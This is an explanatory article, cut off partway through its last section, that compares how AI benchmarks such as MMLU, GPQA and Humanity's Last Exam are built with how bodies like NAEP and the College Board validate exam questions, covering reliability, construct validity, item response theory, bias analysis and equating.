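# The validity of AI benchmarks compared with the validation of human examinations

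## What a test score means and how its quality is judged

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. The answer key lists the answer counted as correct for each item, and a system's score is usually the percentage of items on which its answer matches the key. MMLU, a widely cited benchmark of general knowledge, has about 14,000 items in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy.

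Examinations for people look much like AI benchmarks, but they usually go through more checks before anyone relies on the scores. The institution behind a large examination reviews each question, pilots it (tries it on test-takers before it counts), estimates its difficulty and gathers evidence for what the scores mean. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks are released without most of these steps, and that their makers rarely revise them afterwards.

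Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Some would apply psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, directly to benchmarks. Others hold that each claim about an AI system needs its own validity case, built from scratch. A third group holds that benchmarks exist to rank models and can do that without full validation. Most of the terms used in this dispute come from human testing, where they have fairly exact meanings.

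### Constructs, replications and error

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. That score describes its performance on those problems, but people usually want to make the broader claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, which is an ability or trait that test makers want to measure but nobody can observe directly. In the US National Academies' plain-language explanation, reliability concerns whether a test measures something consistently, and validity concerns what it measures.

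Reliability is how consistent scores would be if someone repeated the measurement with other items, runs or scorers. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) bases its account on this idea of repetition. A test-taker's true score is the average over many repetitions, and measurement error is the difference between that average and the score actually obtained. No single kind of repetition is correct, so the investigator has to decide what may vary, and the true score changes with that decision.

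The most obvious ways to repeat a benchmark measurement are to use a fresh set of similar items, to run the same model again (language models often choose their words partly at random, so answers can change between runs) and, where answers are free-form, to use a different scorer. Running a model ten times on the same items shows how much its score varies between runs, but not how much the score depends on the choice of items. Lee and Harris describe a similar problem in human testing, in which an investigator wants to know whether applicants would keep their rank order on another day with other questions, but reports coefficient alpha, a statistic that compares the parts of one sitting. Alpha does not account for differences between days, so it probably overstates the reliability that the investigator cares about.

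The standard error turns inconsistency into score points. For an accuracy score p on n independent items, the simplest version is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model answers 80% of 1,000 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Across many sets of 1,000 items drawn from the same source, about 95% would put the model within 2.5 points of its true score. Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error. The formula assumes that the items are independent. If ten questions are about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all ten, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

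The formula also assumes that the answer key is correct. The common reference on testing is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition dates from 2014. Three American associations publish it jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). They named a committee in 2024 to revise it. In its chapter on reliability, the *Standards* uses a wrong key as an example of systematic error, which shifts scores in the same direction each time. According to the *Standards*, such an error lowers validity but does not affect reliability, so a small standard error does not rule it out.

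### Why a test is not valid in itself

Early on, a test was considered valid if it measured what it was supposed to measure. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, explains that psychologists gave up this definition because most of their constructs are too elusive for anyone to check directly whether a test measures them. The definition also invites what Cliff called the nominalistic fallacy, the assumption that a test measures something because it is named after it. A second definition relied on correlations. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates." This works if there is a gold standard to correlate with, but most constructs have none, and if one existed, the new test might be unnecessary.

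*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the case where no gold standard exists. It imagines a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, there are other possible explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks for results that would differ depending on which explanation is right. In the example, X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

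Construct validity is how far a test score reflects the construct the test is meant to measure. Researchers support a claim of construct validity by testing a set of related predictions, any of which could fail. Cronbach and Meehl concede that when two tests of one construct don't correlate as expected, researchers can't tell from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in the first test, the second, or the idea of the construct.

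Criterion validity, the older and simpler notion, is how well scores agree with or predict an outcome outside the test, such as college grades. Cronbach and Meehl kept it but denied that the outcome always deserves more trust than the test. They compared tests to the thermometer, which people first had reason to take seriously because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch. Physicists eventually explained why, and people no longer use touch to correct thermometer readings.

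In 1955 construct validity was still considered one of four types of validity. Two years later Loevinger argued that, from a scientific standpoint, it was the whole of validity. She compared predicting an outcome without a theory to learning to boil an egg by trial and error, which is useful but contributes nothing to chemistry. Samuel Messick, of the American test maker Educational Testing Service, gave this unified view its fullest form in a 1989 chapter and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). On this view, validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them, and it is a property of what the scores mean. Because scores depend on the test-takers and the setting as well as the items, evidence from one population may not hold for another. Cronbach and Meehl had defined a construct as a "postulated attribute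 of people", which leaves open whether and how the idea applies to a language model.

Messick names two main ways an interpretation of test scores can fail. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. This variance can make a test too hard, as when a science exam requires advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when some readers already know the passage in a comprehension test. Contamination in AI benchmarks, where benchmark items or their answers appear in a model's training data, closely resembles that last case.

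The 2014 *Standards* from AERA, APA and NCME also tie validity to particular interpretations of scores for particular uses, and call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A school mathematics test might be used to place a pupil in a course, award a diploma or inform college admission. Each use rests on a different claim, so evidence that supports course placement does not justify the other uses. A user who applies the scores to a purpose the developer has not supported is responsible for supplying the evidence.

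Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, report that some theorists prefer a narrower definition, which leaves out how scores are used and covers only whether the test measures what its makers intend. Sireci and Benítez reply that actions based on scores affect people, so those actions need justifying too. For example, a benchmark might measure skill at short programming puzzles very well but be a poor guide for a company choosing a coding assistant. It would still be valid under the narrow definition, even though the company's use of its scores would lack support under the wide one.

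### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards* sort validity evidence by source. Evidence from different sources contributes to a single judgement, and a given claim may need only some of them.

Evidence from test content concerns how well the items match the domain they represent, and it usually comes from experts. Sireci and Benítez describe a reading test for adults in Massachusetts, for which specialists rated on a six-point scale how well each of more than a thousand items measured its curriculum objective. Only 73% of the items reached a median rating of 4, and the developers marked the rest for revision or removal.

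A second source of validity evidence is response processes, meaning what test-takers do to reach an answer. The *Standards* give the example of a test of mathematical reasoning, where it matters whether people reason about the problem or follow a routine that happens to fit those particular items. Interviews can reveal unexpected differences in how people interpret a question. When Spanish and Dutch respondents rated how important family was to them, many of the Spaniards had uncles and cousins in mind, because *familia* includes them, while the Dutch word *gezin* means the household. The two sets of ratings were therefore not comparable, though this might not have been detectable from the ratings alone.

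Internal structure is how a test's items relate to one another. If a test is meant to measure one ability, people who succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. If it is meant to measure four, the items should fall into four groups. Sireci and Benítez cite a test of "computational thinking", which the underlying theory divided into several components, but the responses suggested a single component closer to algorithmic thinking. Psychometricians also examine internal structure for differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item is harder for one group than for another of the same ability, and for measurement invariance, which holds when a test relates to its construct in the same way in different groups.

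Relations to other variables include the criterion studies already described and comparisons between tests. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). The Massachusetts programme also has a mathematics test, and 178 students had taken both its reading and mathematics tests and a separate high-school equivalency examination. The two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67, while correlations across subjects ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. This difference supports interpreting the scores as measures of reading and mathematics. Without the lower correlations across subjects, the 0.73 could equally well reflect general skill at taking examinations.

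Consequences are the most contested source of validity evidence. The *Standards* gives the example of a school district that screens children for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If high scorers do better in kindergarten, that supports using the score as a predictor. But if the district claims that screening benefits children most, it needs different evidence, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending. A bad outcome counts against the validity of an interpretation only when someone can trace it to a flaw in the test, such as an underrepresented construct or an irrelevant demand in the items.

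### Describing a single item

Classical analysis gives each item two numbers, difficulty and discrimination. Item difficulty is the share of test-takers who get the item right, so a high figure means an easy item. Item discrimination is how well the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones, often measured as the correlation between success on the item and the score on the remaining items. The score excludes the item because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself. Discrimination can't be computed for an item that everybody gets right. A benchmark full of such items is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best models.

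Both numbers depend on who sat the test: an item that is easy for physicists is hard for ten-year-olds. Item response theory (IRT) tries to pull the two influences apart, by modelling the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. An introduction from Penn State defines b as the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance is about 73% when ability is 1 above difficulty, and about 27% when it is 1 below. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. Calibration means estimating b and any other item properties from test-takers' responses. Because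 the zero is arbitrary, two separately calibrated versions of a test need a link before their scores can share a scale. Making that link is part of equating, the adjustment that makes scores from different versions comparable.

The Rasch model is relevant to the common practice of reporting one average score per AI model. If a test-taker gets exactly one of two items, j and k, right, the odds that it was j rather than k are e^(b_k − b_j), where b is an item's difficulty. These odds don't depend on ability, so knowing which item the test-taker got right adds nothing to what the number of right answers shows about ability. Truong and colleagues use the converse, that answers must follow a Rasch model if the total score holds all their information about ability and answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed. Anyone who treats average accuracy as a complete summary of ability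 is therefore assuming a Rasch model, knowingly or not.

Real items are rarely so uniform. The three-parameter model, which AIR's *Three Parameter Logistic Model* traces to Birnbaum in 1968, adds a discrimination a and a guessing parameter c:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

A larger a makes the curve steeper around b. The parameter c is the curve's floor, the chance that a test-taker of very low ability picks the right option, and would be around 0.25 with four options. With that floor, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has about a 0.80 chance of success when a = 1 and about 0.91 when a = 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is now 0.625 instead of one half. Once items differ in a, the number of correct answers no longer contains all the information the responses give about ability, because success on an item with a steep curve provides more of that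 information than success on an item with a flat one.

### Six models and one wrong key

This example illustrates these quantities with six models, A to F, answering five items. A 1 means that the scoring rule marked the answer correct. The key for item 5 is wrong. A, B and C gave the right answer to that item, while D, E and F gave the wrong answer in the key.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score on items 1–4 | Total, wrong key | Total, corrected key |
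|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Item 5's discrimination reveals a problem that its difficulty does not. Half the models "pass" it, exactly as on item 3, but the correlation between item 5 and the score on the other four items is about −0.89. The models that do best on the other items fail item 5, and the weakest "pass" it. A Rasch curve cannot describe such an item because the curve always rises with ability, and in the three-parameter model the discrimination parameter *a* would have to be negative.

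The wrong key also affects the comparison between models. C and D tie at 3 points under the wrong key, but with the corrected key C has 4 and D has 2. The error affects the analysis of other items too, because an analyst judges them against a score that includes item 5. Item 3 is sound, but its discrimination is only 0.45 under the wrong key, compared with 0.89 under the right one.

Reliability depends on what is repeated. If the six models took the same test again and gave the same answers, the wrong key would produce the same wrong totals, and the scores would look perfectly stable. KR-20, which estimates reliability from the agreement among items in a single sitting, is 0.06 with the wrong key and 0.89 with the corrected one. The rule that a bad key harms validity but not reliability therefore holds for repeated sittings, but a coefficient of internal consistency such as KR-20 can still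 reveal the error.

Truong and colleagues correlate each item with the full total, including the item under suspicion. For item 5 this gives −0.78 instead of −0.89, because the item's own score is part of the total; on a benchmark of a thousand items the difference would be negligible. They also explain why a negative correlation is grounds for suspicion but not proof of a faulty item. Under the Rasch model every such correlation must be positive, but a benchmark that mixes several skills can contain a sound item on which the generally stronger models do worse. Five items are far too few to tell whether an item is faulty or measures a different skill (the standard error on C's corrected 80% is about 18 points), and even with many more, someone has to read the question and check the answer key.

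## How examination bodies build and validate a test

Two American tests show how much work can go into one examination question. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of schoolchildren in reading, mathematics and other subjects, and reports results for groups such as the pupils of a state. The SAT, a digital test from the non-profit College Board, gives each student a score that many universities use in admissions. Questions go through much the same steps in both tests, and most of the steps are meant to catch a particular fault.

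### Frameworks and item writing

NAEP starts with a framework, which sets out what a test in a subject should cover, and specifications that translate the framework into numbers and types of items. According to NAEP, the National Assessment Governing Board develops both with panels that include teachers, researchers, officials and business representatives. Developers can use these documents to guard against construct underrepresentation by counting the items for each part of the subject and writing more where there are gaps. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Voluntary National Tests* (1999) found such gaps in a national test of reading and mathematics that was being prepared under the same board. Contractors had written more than 3,000 items, but too few in algebra for the pilot test, even if every algebra item passed review. Experts who examined a sample also found few items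 that called for higher-order thinking.

For the SAT, the College Board asked 1,645 college teachers which skills students need for college, and 2,686 school teachers which ones they teach. College Board's *Digital SAT Research Summary* (2023) reports that every English skill on the test reached the chosen threshold of importance. A few mathematics skills fell short, but the College Board kept them for completeness. It also tried different time limits, because the SAT is not meant to test speed. It then added four minutes to the Reading and Writing section and dropped two questions from each section.

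Subject specialists write the items. NAEP's contractor produces more than twice as many as the test needs, because later steps remove many of them. The SAT's specialists write templates instead, and software generates the items from them. College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) calls the templates "parent models" and the items "child items". Items from the same template differ only in incidental details. For example, a question about how many calories a brown bear needs each day could use various figures between 5,000 and 20,000. Templates supply many interchangeable items, so leaks do less damage, but the developers have to check that the items are equally hard.

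### Reviews and interviews

Other specialists check each draft item for content faults, such as a wrong answer key or a mismatch with its specification, and may accept it, send it back for revision or drop it. When experts working with the National Research Council examined 105 draft items for the proposed national test, they marked roughly half for further review. Some reading items had no clearly correct answer, others had two, and pupils could perhaps have answered some without reading the passage. The council regarded this as normal so early in development. The developers expected to discard 15% of their items before the pilot test.

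Fairness reviewers look for content that could offend, distract or confuse some test-takers for reasons unrelated to the construct. On the proposed national test, they found possible bias in 10 to 15% of the mathematics items and problems in about 5% of the reading passages. Editing could fix most of these, though writers could not freely change copyrighted passages. For the SAT, outside reviewers check every reading and writing item and every mathematics item with a real-world setting. Editors and accessibility staff separately check for language errors and for items that display badly on screen.

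In a cognitive interview, a student thinks aloud while answering. This can reveal a right answer reached for the wrong reason, or a wrong answer from someone who has the skill. The contractors for the proposed national test tried 584 items on 430 students this way, which the National Research Council said went well beyond the usual practice. The results were meant to guide revision, but the interviews took place before the ordinary reviews had finished. Reviewers could have found many of the same problems more cheaply, so nobody could tell how much the interviews had added.

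The College Board used interviews differently, to gather evidence about the digital SAT as a whole. In 2023, 49 students thought aloud while answering 20 items each, with 26 students working on reading and writing and 23 on mathematics. For each item, researchers counted the students who answered correctly without showing the kind of reasoning the item was supposed to require. They considered an item to have performed as intended if the count was five or fewer. All 20 reading and writing items met this criterion, as did 17 of the 20 in mathematics. Two of the other three exceeded the limit, but the researchers judged from the transcripts that students were still reasoning in complex ways. Nobody answered the third correctly, so its count was zero, and the researchers set it aside as an outlier. The criterion is lenient for hard items, because an item that only five students answer correctly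 will pass however those students reasoned.

### The pilot test

Reviewers predict how students will respond to an item, and a pilot test checks the prediction. NAEP pilots items in many of the states that will take part in the next assessment. *Create the Assessment*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which develops NAEP's items, lists clarity, difficulty and timing among the things the pilot examines. Developers revise items based on the results and put them through the reviews again. According to NCES's *Cognitive Items and Instruments*, a subject committee and then the Governing Board must approve the final selection.

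The SAT hides its pilot inside the live test. Each student answers eight unscored items, four in each section, and can't tell them from the 90 that count, so there is no reason to try less hard on them. At least 1,000 students answer each new item, and at least 5,000 answer items from the same parent model. The College Board then looks more closely at any item with one of these features:

- more than 90% or fewer than 20% of students get it right;
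- its discrimination is below 0.20;
- choosing one of the wrong options correlates above 0.05 with the test score.

The last rule works well for detecting wrong keys and second defensible answers, because both lead strong students to choose an option that the key counts as wrong. If staff confirm a problem in one child item, they withdraw the entire parent model. They also withdraw it if the expected shares of correct answers for its child items differ by more than 10 percentage points, or if its overall discrimination is negative. Specialists then revise the template and pilot it again, or archive it if they see no way to repair it.

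The College Board pilots only some of the child items from each template. If those perform similarly, it assigns the same statistics to the rest, which can then count towards scores without being piloted. This is reasonable if the template varies only incidental details, but the statistics for the unpiloted items are still inferred.

According to the National Research Council, 30 to 75% of items typically survive screening that includes data from test-takers, depending on the type of item and the care taken earlier. NAEP falls within that range, since about half of its new items fail at the pilot stage, according to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022). The failed items stay in the inventory for possible revision.

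| Type of item | Creation and review | Pilot test |
|---|---|---|
| Selected response (choose an answer) | $1,000–2,500 | $25,000–35,000 |
| Constructed response (write an answer) | $1,500–3,500 | $35,000–45,000 |
| Scenario-based task | $6,000–20,000 | $45,000–55,000 |
| Average for a typical mix | about $3,700 | about $36,500 |

Since half of the items fail, these averages imply a cost of roughly $80,000 for each item that reaches the test. NAEP is expensive, however, and its pilot figures probably include a share of fixed costs such as planning and equipment. The National Academies panel found few published figures for other programmes, but estimated that they spend between a few hundred dollars and $3,000 to create, review and pilot a conventional item. In NAEP, piloting an item with pupils accounts for about nine-tenths of its cost, and writing and reviewing it account for the rest.

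### Items that are harder for one group

Fairness reviewers can't foresee every item that will cause problems for a particular group, so developers also search the pilot data for differential item functioning (DIF). A difference between groups in average success on an item is not enough to show DIF. Suppose groups X and Y have 400 students each. In group X, 100 students have low scores on the whole test and 300 have high scores. In group Y, 300 have low scores and 100 have high scores.

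| | Group X, share correct | Group Y, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, low scorers | 50% | 50% |
| Item 1, high scorers | 80% | 80% |
| Item 1, everyone | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Item 2, low scorers | 50% | 20% |
| Item 2, high scorers | 80% | 50% |
| Item 2, everyone | 72.5% | 27.5% |

Item 1 has a 15-point gap between the groups but no DIF, because students with similar scores do equally well on it in both groups. Item 2 is harder for group Y at both score levels. Among low scorers, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 in group X and 1 to 4 in group Y. Among high scorers, they are 4 to 1 in group X and 1 to 1 in group Y. So group X's odds are four times as high at both levels. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which the College Board uses, pools these odds ratios across score levels, and a pooled ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The College Board sorts the results into classes A (no significant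 DIF), B (moderate) and C (strong), and rejects any parent model in class C for any subgroup.

The method matches students by their scores on the same test, so it cannot detect a disadvantage to group Y that is equal across all items. In that case, the group's scores used for matching would also be too low, and no single item would stand out.

### Calibration, assembly and equating

Calibration places each remaining item on the ability scale. The College Board estimates the properties of new items while holding those of the scored items fixed, which puts both on the same scale. An item whose responses don't fit the model goes back for review. The College Board also uses four indices of fit to test the model's assumption that each section measures a single ability. Two of them almost always support the assumption, while the other two fall below the desired level for some versions of the test.

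Developers then assemble items into forms, the versions that students take. A badly assembled form could cover the subject unevenly or be harder than another. NAEP divides its items into blocks and gives each pupil only a few blocks. In its fully balanced design, each block appears equally often alongside every other block and in every position, so that tiredness late in the test doesn't make some items look harder than they are. For the SAT, software selects items to meet many requirements for content and difficulty. The College Board rejects forms that miss its statistical targets, then simulates thousands of responses to each remaining form and approves the form only if the estimated reliability of each section score is at least 0.90.

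Simulation leaves out some of what makes real scores vary, such as a bad night's sleep. Comparing students' scores from two real sittings includes these effects. Among 41,120 students who took the earlier paper SAT in both March and May 2022, total scores correlated at 0.93 and section scores at 0.88 and 0.90. This is close to the repetition on another day, with other questions, that Lee and Harris's investigator wanted.

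Even when developers match two forms carefully, one may be slightly harder, and equating corrects for the difference. Suppose the same students take forms P and Q, each with 40 items. On P, 70% of them score 28 or less. On Q, which is harder, 70% score 25 or less. The equipercentile method treats scores with the same percentile rank as equivalent, so 25 on Q counts the same as 28 on P. Without equating, a student at this level would lose three points by taking Q. The College Board used this method in 2022 to link the paper and digital SAT, with students who took both about a month apart, and concluded that a score of 540, for example, meant the same on either.

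The College Board now equates the digital SAT in advance and does not adjust scores after the test. Because all items share one scale, the software can build forms on which a student of a given ability should score within half a point of the same target. Fair scoring therefore depends heavily on the calibration of the items. If an item has become easier since its pilot, perhaps because students have practised similar ones, the students who get it gain an advantage that is not corrected later. The College Board monitors items for this drift and may recalibrate or withdraw them.

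### Cut scores and security

Many users want a category as well as a score. NAEP reports achievement as basic, proficient or advanced, and the SAT has a benchmark for college and career readiness in each section. Choosing the scores at which these categories begin is called standard setting. In a common approach, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, judges imagine a student who only just belongs in the category and estimate that student's chance of answering each item correctly. The sum of these chances is the cut score, so an average chance of 0.6 over 40 items gives a cut score of 24.

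The procedure guards against an arbitrary boundary, although the result still rests on judgement. The National Research Council noted that the validity of NAEP's achievement levels had been much discussed, and that it depended on whether the description of each level matched the skills of the pupils placed there. Developers do not reject individual items at this step, but if a test has too few items at the advanced level, as the council suspected of the proposed national test, they have to write more before they can say much about advanced pupils. The College Board reports that in simulations about 95% of test-takers fall on the correct side of its readiness benchmarks. That figure concerns measurement error and would be just as high if the benchmarks were in the wrong place.

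Examination bodies also protect the security of their items, because an item that students have seen beforehand partly measures memory. The College Board aims to show any one child item to no more than 5% of test-takers and pilots new items only in the United States. It also excludes students whose scores are under investigation from its item analysis. NAEP publishes some items but keeps most secret so that it can reuse them, typically across four administrations. After each main assessment, NAEP staff examine the items again and, rarely, drop one whose statistics still look wrong.

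### Do the scores predict anything?

None of these steps shows that a student with a high SAT score will do well at university. To test that, the College Board recruited first-year students to take the digital SAT in autumn 2022 and later collected their grades. The analysis covered 1,889 students at 11 universities. Their total scores correlated at 0.39 with their first-year grade averages, or 0.57 after a statistical correction.

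The correction adjusts for restriction of range. Universities mostly enrol students with fairly high scores, and a correlation is weaker within such a narrow band than across all test-takers. The figure of 0.57 estimates what the correlation would be if the students' scores varied as much as those of everyone in the class of 2022 who took the SAT. This correction is standard practice, and the raw figure is almost certainly too low, but nobody observed university grades for the test-takers outside the sample, so the higher figure depends on the statistical model. High-school grades had a corrected correlation of 0.54 (0.27 uncorrected), and SAT scores and high-school grades together reached 0.66 (0.46 uncorrected).

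The section scores also help predict grades in a particular subject. Among students with a high-school average of 4.0, those who scored 700 in SAT mathematics had an estimated 87% chance of averaging at least a B in first-year college mathematics, against 49% for those who scored 500. The evidence that the two sections measure different things is more mixed, because students who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Scores on the two sections correlated at 0.63 before correction and 0.81 after it.

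Most of this evidence comes from the College Board, which sells the test. Its *SAT Validity* lists more than two dozen of its own studies, nearly all favourable. Some outside research is also favourable. Overdeck, an American education foundation, summarises a 2025 working paper by Friedman, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine on a group of highly selective universities. Students there with the same SAT or ACT score (the ACT is a rival test) had similar academic success whatever their background. High-school grades predicted little. A student with a 4.0 average could expect a first-year average less than 0.1 points above that of a student with a 3.2. Results from such selective universities may not hold elsewhere, and in the College Board's broader sample school grades were much better predictors.

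### Gaps in validation practice

Examination bodies and researchers gather some of the five sources of evidence in the *Standards* far more often than others. *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Song, Cleaves and colleagues, 2025) covers 218 studies of tests and other assessments of medical students. Of these, 62% reported evidence on relations to other variables and 47% on internal structure, but only 11% on response processes and 5% on consequences. Researchers often assumed that national examinations were valid and used them to check other assessments. The SAT is better documented. Its manual's evidence on response processes comes from the interviews with those 49 students and from larger studies of how easily students can enter answers and use the testing software. But only the interviews examined how students reason, and the manual's validity chapter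 has no section on consequences.

One possible reply is that the consequences of using a test don't belong in a judgement of what its scores mean. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that what a score means and whether anyone should use it are separate questions, and that no one has produced the single overall judgement of both that Messick called for. Suppose a state requires pupils to pass a biology examination before they can graduate. If the rule drives some pupils out of school, that is a reason to reconsider the rule, but the scores still measure biology as well as before. Cizek would justify each use of a test separately, with methods from programme evaluation such as cost-benefit analysis.

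Cizek excludes the consequences of testing from validity, but allows for rare exceptions. In one experiment, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the men stood so close to the assembly line that their longer arms got in the way. Their poor results were a consequence of testing, and they showed that a test of packing speed was partly measuring arm length. Even on Cizek's view, an institution needs evidence before it acts on scores. Moving consequences out of validity only changes who should collect that evidence and how.

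Newton (2016), in *Macro- and Micro-Validation*, points out that Cizek's argument might explain why studies of consequences are scarce, but not why studies of response processes are. Newton, who works at Ofqual, the examinations regulator for England, also objects that the five sources of evidence leave out most of the testing process. For instance, none of them covers checking that staff administer a test properly. The *Standards* partly recognise this, since the same chapter adds that validity also depends on careful construction, scoring, equating and standard setting. Newton compares the usual validation study to a customer asking whether a product works, and wants validation to begin by asking, as an engineer would, whether each part is built as it should be.

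The proposed national test shows why it matters to check that the steps in building a test are carried out properly each time. The National Research Council considered the test's planned reviews rigorous and its interviews unusually thorough. But the timetable left less than a week between the end of the interviews and the deadline for feedback to the item writers, and less than another week to revise many items. Other testing programmes known to the council took several months over this work. After the council objected, the Governing Board extended the schedule by three months.

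## How AI benchmarks are built and why steps are missing

MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam all test academic knowledge, but they obtained their questions in different ways. MMLU collected existing questions. GPQA had experts write new ones and check each other's work. Humanity's Last Exam invited submissions from around the world and kept questions that AI models got wrong.

### Collecting, commissioning and crowdsourcing

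Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, report that university students gathered MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination, undergraduate course questions and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. This was a quick way to cover 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions each, more than most examinations for people contain. Some of the original publishers may have reviewed their questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe no review or pilot test of their own. They looked for signs that models had memorised the questions, and they tried the test on crowd workers, who got 34.5% right. They estimated that experts would get 89.8% right by combining the scores of top candidates in the original examinations, where these were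 known, with educated guesses.

GPQA, from late 2023, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, describes it as a high-effort project in the organisation's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* Several experts reviewed each question, and experts from other fields also tried it, which showed, for example, whether physicists found a chemistry question hard. Of the three projects, GPQA came closest to a pilot test on people, but a handful of answers per question is far too few to estimate a question's discrimination.

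Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions supplied its 2,500 public questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Contributors had to include a worked solution and first try each question on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and in a second round organisers and reviewers chose the final set.

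The filter keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key. If the models solve 800 of the 950 sound questions and their answers never match a wrong key, 200 questions remain. Of these, 25% have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the original submissions. A very low success rate makes an SAT item suspect, but HLE accepted a question only if every model's answer was marked wrong.

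Human reviewers therefore had many errors to catch, but HLE did not require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later tried to compensate by auditing two samples of 200 questions, from which they estimated that experts disagreed about 15.4% of the public questions, and by running a public programme for reporting errors after release. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

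The filter also affects the first published scores. Four of the eight models in HLE's main results had been used to filter the questions, and they scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design. However, the other four scored only between 3.0% and 13.4%, so the questions were also hard for models not used in the filtering.

The table compares the three benchmarks, as first released, with the steps of a large examination.

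| Examination step | MMLU | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for the content | Partly: list of subjects | Partly: three sciences | Partly: rules for submissions, no quota for each subject |
| Specialists write the items | Partly: students collected existing questions | Done | Done |
| Review of items and answer keys | Not done | Done | Partly: two rounds, but limited checking of solutions |
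| Checks on how test-takers reason | Not done | Not done | Partly: contributors could revise items that models got right by faulty reasoning |
| Pilot test | Not done | Partly: experts tried the questions | Partly: models only, to select for difficulty |
| Fairness review and DIF analysis | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Calibration and equating | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Reference points for reading a score | Partly: crowd workers tested, expert level estimated | Done: experts' own results | Not done |
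| Security | Partly: makers promised a list of sources to avoid | Partly: measures to keep questions out of training data | Partly: some questions kept private |
| Evidence that scores predict an outside outcome | Not done | Not done | Not done |

The lack of equating and DIF analysis matters less than the other gaps. A benchmark with a single fixed set of questions has no second version to equate, and DIF analysis is useful only when there is a reason to compare particular groups of models. The lack of item statistics and of any outside criterion is harder to excuse, because people use all three benchmarks to make claims about what models know and can do.

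### How common the gaps are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of these practices. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

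One reviewer judged each paper. A second reviewer also judged a random sample of 46 papers, and the two agreed with an average kappa of .524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, the version of kappa used here would be .524 if two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Many of these questions call for judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, so the percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

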